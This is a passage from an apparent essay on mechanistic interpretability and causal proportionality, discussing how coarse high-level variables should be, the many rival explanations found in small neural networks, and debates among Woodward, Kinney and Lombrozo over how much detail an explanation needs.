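But a single number doesn't show whether a variable is too coarse or too fine. Suppose a different network has four equally common response patterns, and a two-valued variable separates them into two pairs. This variable is too coarse, since it conveys only 1 of the 2 bits that matter. Its PROP is 0.5, the same as for the exact pair in the matching network, which is too fine. Reporting missing and surplus information separately is more useful.

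The size of the surplus also depends on how often each value occurs. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause, and the same is true of the surplus. If only 10 per cent of first pairs mismatched, with both kinds of mismatch equally common, the surplus of the three-valued B₁ would fall from 0.5 bits to 0.1. The two kinds could still be merged, because whether there is a surplus depends only on which values occur.

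### Needless detail spread over several variables

The repaired definition has a gap. Suppose an algorithm has a separate two-valued variable for each of the units h₁ to h₄ and treats a pair as a mismatch if either of its two units is active. This algorithm is an exact abstraction of the matching network. Its variables' values can't be merged, because merging the two values of any variable would make it a constant, and each unit affects some answers. The algorithm therefore counts as proportionate, even though it still records which digit was larger.

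No variable has surplus information on its own. The 0.5 bits of surplus are in h₁ and h₂ jointly, and she can remove this surplus only by first combining the two units into one variable. So the definition should also require that no merge is possible after variables are combined.

That requirement is too strong. If she may combine h₁ and h₂, she may also combine all four units. When she transplants all four together, their nine joint states have only two different effects, one for each answer, so she can merge the units into a single variable that records the answer. Pîslar and colleagues called this kind of model trivial. If she may also drop variables, she can drop this one too.

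| What the algorithm has between input and output | Joint inner states | Can she merge values of any one variable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a variable for each of h₁ to h₄ | 9 | No |
| B₁ and B₂ with three values each | 9 | Yes |
| B₁ and B₂ with two values each | 4 | No |
| one variable for the answer | 2 | No |
| nothing | none | No |

Every algorithm in the table is an exact abstraction of the network under its own alignment. The last one only lists the answer for each input, so it has no inner parts to swap. Two networks that solve a task by different methods have the same list, so it can't explain how either works.

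She could even go on to treat the input as one variable and merge its 16 values into two, "inputs with the answer yes" and "inputs with the answer no". The explanation would then be that the network answers "yes" because it received an input to which it answers "yes".

### What has to stay fixed

To prevent this collapse, the researcher must first decide which variables she may combine or drop, and only then look for the coarsest algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva similarly argue that leaving the level of computational abstraction open leads to pathological definitions of when two algorithms are equivalent. They reserve the word "interpretation" for an algorithm at a chosen level.

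They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two-valued and three-valued algorithms for the matching task are not equivalent. A network with separate units for the two kinds of mismatch implements both, but one with a single unit for any mismatch implements only the two-valued algorithm. In general, the coarser of two such algorithms has more possible implementations. The bare table has the most, since every network that solves the task implements it.

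Sun and Toneva also show that networks that perform the same task can share more than their behaviour. They hand-wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. Four sort the list first and two count duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each procedure, all at least 96 per cent accurate, and measured how easily a linear map could turn one transformer's internal representations into another's. On a scale where 1 means that such comparisons can't separate two groups of models, pairs of different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure scored 0.01. Networks that give nearly identical answers can therefore have measurably different internal representations.

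Blanchard's reason for preferring "red" to a list of everything that causes pecking suggests which variables may be combined. Going from "scarlet" to "red" merges only alternatives, such as scarlet and crimson, because a target can't be both. Going from "red" to "red or tickled" merges distinct circumstances, because a red target and a tickle can each occur with or without the other.

In the matching network, h₁ and h₂ are never active on the same input, so their active states are alternatives. B₁ and B₂ are distinct, since both values of one occur with both values of the other. If a rule let her merge only alternatives, she could combine h₁ with h₂ but not B₁ with B₂, and she would end up with the standard algorithm.

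The rule has two weaknesses. Blanchard calls circumstances distinct when they are logically and conceptually independent, but h₁ and h₂ exclude each other only because of the network's weights. A researcher can force both to be active. He also limits his argument to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of everything that can cause pecking is a perfectly good answer. An algorithm describes how a network behaves in general, so Blanchard's reason for stopping at "red" may not apply to it.

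### Several coarsest algorithms

The coarsest determinate variable for a single effect is unique, as the first section showed. An algorithm also has a unique coarsest exact version if its variables and their connections are fixed, its output may not be coarsened, and its rules cover every combination of values. If two different sets of merges each keep the algorithm exact, making all of them together does too, because each merge leaves the later variables in the same group as before. Any two rival results can therefore be coarsened further into one.

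Once she can choose which variables to combine, there may be several coarsest algorithms. Suppose a network copies three binary digits to the units h₁, h₂ and h₃ and then answers whether the number of 1s is odd. Three algorithms describe it equally well:

- Find the parity of the first and second digits, then combine it with the third.
- Find the parity of the second and third digits, then combine it with the first.
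- Find the parity of the first and third digits, then combine it with the second.

Each has one inner variable with two values, and she aligns this variable with the corresponding two units. Swapping those units gives the predicted answer for all 64 combinations of base and source. Merging the two values reduces the number of correct predictions to 32. All three algorithms pass the merge test, and none is a coarser version of another.

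In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found many more rival explanations in trained networks. They studied both circuits and alignments in the tiny network mentioned earlier, which computes whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each perform the task perfectly on their own. The units of each circuit can be read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways that are consistent with the activations, which gives over 45,000 explanations in total.

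They then trained networks with two inner layers of two to five units each. The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest. When they started from candidate algorithms and looked for perfect alignments, the median rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks.

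The merge test would do little to shorten these lists. All the high-level variables are binary, so merging the values of one turns it into a constant. That is harmless only if the variable never affects the answer. The test can therefore reject only explanations that contain such a variable.

Méloux and colleagues count an algorithm twice if it fits two different parts of the network, so thousands of explanations don't imply thousands of algorithms. But their counts also exclude gates spread over several units and, in the later experiments, circuits that contain most of the network. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to networks with only a few units.

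It is also unclear whether there should be only one proportionate algorithm. Each of the three parity algorithms gives a correct answer to a different question about what would happen if someone changed two of the units together. A researcher can accept all three without calling any one of them *the* algorithm.

### The grain of the effect

The discussion so far has treated the effect as given, but the proportional variable depends on how the effect is specified. Suppose Sophie pecks hard at scarlet, gently at crimson, and not at all at other colours. The proportional variable is red / not red if the effect is whether she pecks, but scarlet / crimson / not red if the effect also includes how hard she pecks.

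The same choice arises in a language model. Two activations may both lead to the answer "yes", one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.60. Researchers can legitimately merge them if they compare only the most likely answer, or keep them apart if they compare probabilities.

Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, ask how fine the effect should be when the cause is given. We can't always choose an effect to which the cause is proportional, because there may not be one. In the original example, the target's being scarlet isn't proportional to any kind of pecking, but it would be odd to conclude that showing the pigeon a scarlet target has no effect.

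Their answer mirrors the account of causes. The cause must still have a determinate effect, but of the effects that meet this condition, they prefer the finest. "The pigeon pecked" is therefore better than "the pigeon touched the food". Coarsening an effect keeps it determinate, just as refining a cause does, so the preference for detail must be reversed for effects.

The finest determinate effect need not be unique. Suppose one value of the cause can lead to either of two probability distributions over four outcomes, depending on how someone brings it about:

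| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first way | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| second way | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Merging e₁ with e₂ and e₃ with e₄ gives probabilities of one half each, whichever way it happens, and so does merging e₁ with e₃ and e₂ with e₄. Neither grouping is finer than the other.

The finest description of an effect can also be too detailed. Eberhardt and colleagues describe a cause that changes the probability that e₃ or e₄ occurs, but always leaves e₃ twice as likely as e₄. Listing the two effects separately suggests that intervening on the cause could change this ratio, which it can't. They therefore allow a second step, which merges effects that the cause can't influence separately.

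This creates a conflict inside an algorithm, because a middle variable is both an effect and a cause. B₁ should have two values as a cause of the answer, but three as an effect of the exact first pair, since that pair determines whether the activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). If she describes the first pair only as "same" or "different", then "different" doesn't determine whether the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and B₁ should have two values again.

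Both versions of B₁ can therefore be right, the two-valued one for explaining why the network gives its answer and the three-valued one for explaining what its first layer does with the digits.

### One virtue among several

Woodward's revised definition of proportionality, discussed earlier, doesn't penalise surplus detail. His 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face* also treats proportionality as a matter of degree. As Kinney and Lombrozo report, he considers a variable more proportional the more of the effect's dependencies it represents correctly. They illustrate this with a light controlled by a switch or a dial. The dial has ten positions, five of which turn the light on and five off. Both variables give complete control over the light, so both are as proportional as possible. Yet if the dial's positions are equally common, it carries 3.32 bits, of which 2.32 are surplus.

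In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward calls proportionality "a sort of ceteris paribus ideal", meaning that, other things being equal, we prefer more information about dependencies. He adds that we may leave out information that doesn't improve our understanding of what the effect depends on. His view allows merging "first digit larger" with "second digit larger" but doesn't require it.

Kinney and Lombrozo raise the opposite objection. They think people often leave out details that do make a difference, as when they say that smoking causes lung cancer without mentioning how much someone smokes or which brand. Such a description loses information, so it fails determinacy and is less proportional by Woodward's standard, but it may serve its purpose just as well. They draw on Kinney's 2019 argument that whether a distinction is worth having depends on how much someone would pay to learn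 about it before choosing what to do.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients don't smoke and have a 1 per cent risk of cancer. A quarter smoke one brand and have a 20 per cent risk, and a quarter smoke another and have a 22 per cent risk. Missing a cancer means a loss of 100 units, which screening the patient prevents.

| Cost of screening | Expected cost, knowing nothing | Knowing who smokes | Knowing the brand too |
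| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 21 | 11 | 11 | 10.75 |

When screening costs 5 units, the doctor should screen everyone who smokes. The brand carries information about the risk, but knowing it wouldn't change any decision, so she should pay nothing for it. When screening costs 21 units, she should screen only people who smoke the second brand, and knowing the brand is worth 0.25 units per patient. The risks are the same in both rows, so the right grain depends on what she can do and what it costs.

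Woodward regards proportionality as useful for controlling the world, but he doesn't want it to vary with a particular person's preferences. He also says that when he described a theory as leaving out detail "without a significant loss", he meant a theory like thermodynamics. Temperature and pressure preserve practically everything about the molecules of a thin gas that matters to its other large-scale properties.

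Gebharter and Eronen apply their measures to causes at different levels and conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level explanations are independent. They find specificity, or how much control a cause gives, more informative. A finer variable never gives less control than a coarser one, so a researcher who cares only about control has no reason to choose the coarser one.

A merge that removes only surplus doesn't affect any of the decisions in Kinney's argument. If two values have the same effect in every context, nobody trying to influence that effect would pay to tell the values apart, whatever their costs. A researcher can therefore make all such merges without knowing what her readers want to do with the network, as long as they care about the same effect. She needs to know their purposes only when she considers merging values whose effects differ.
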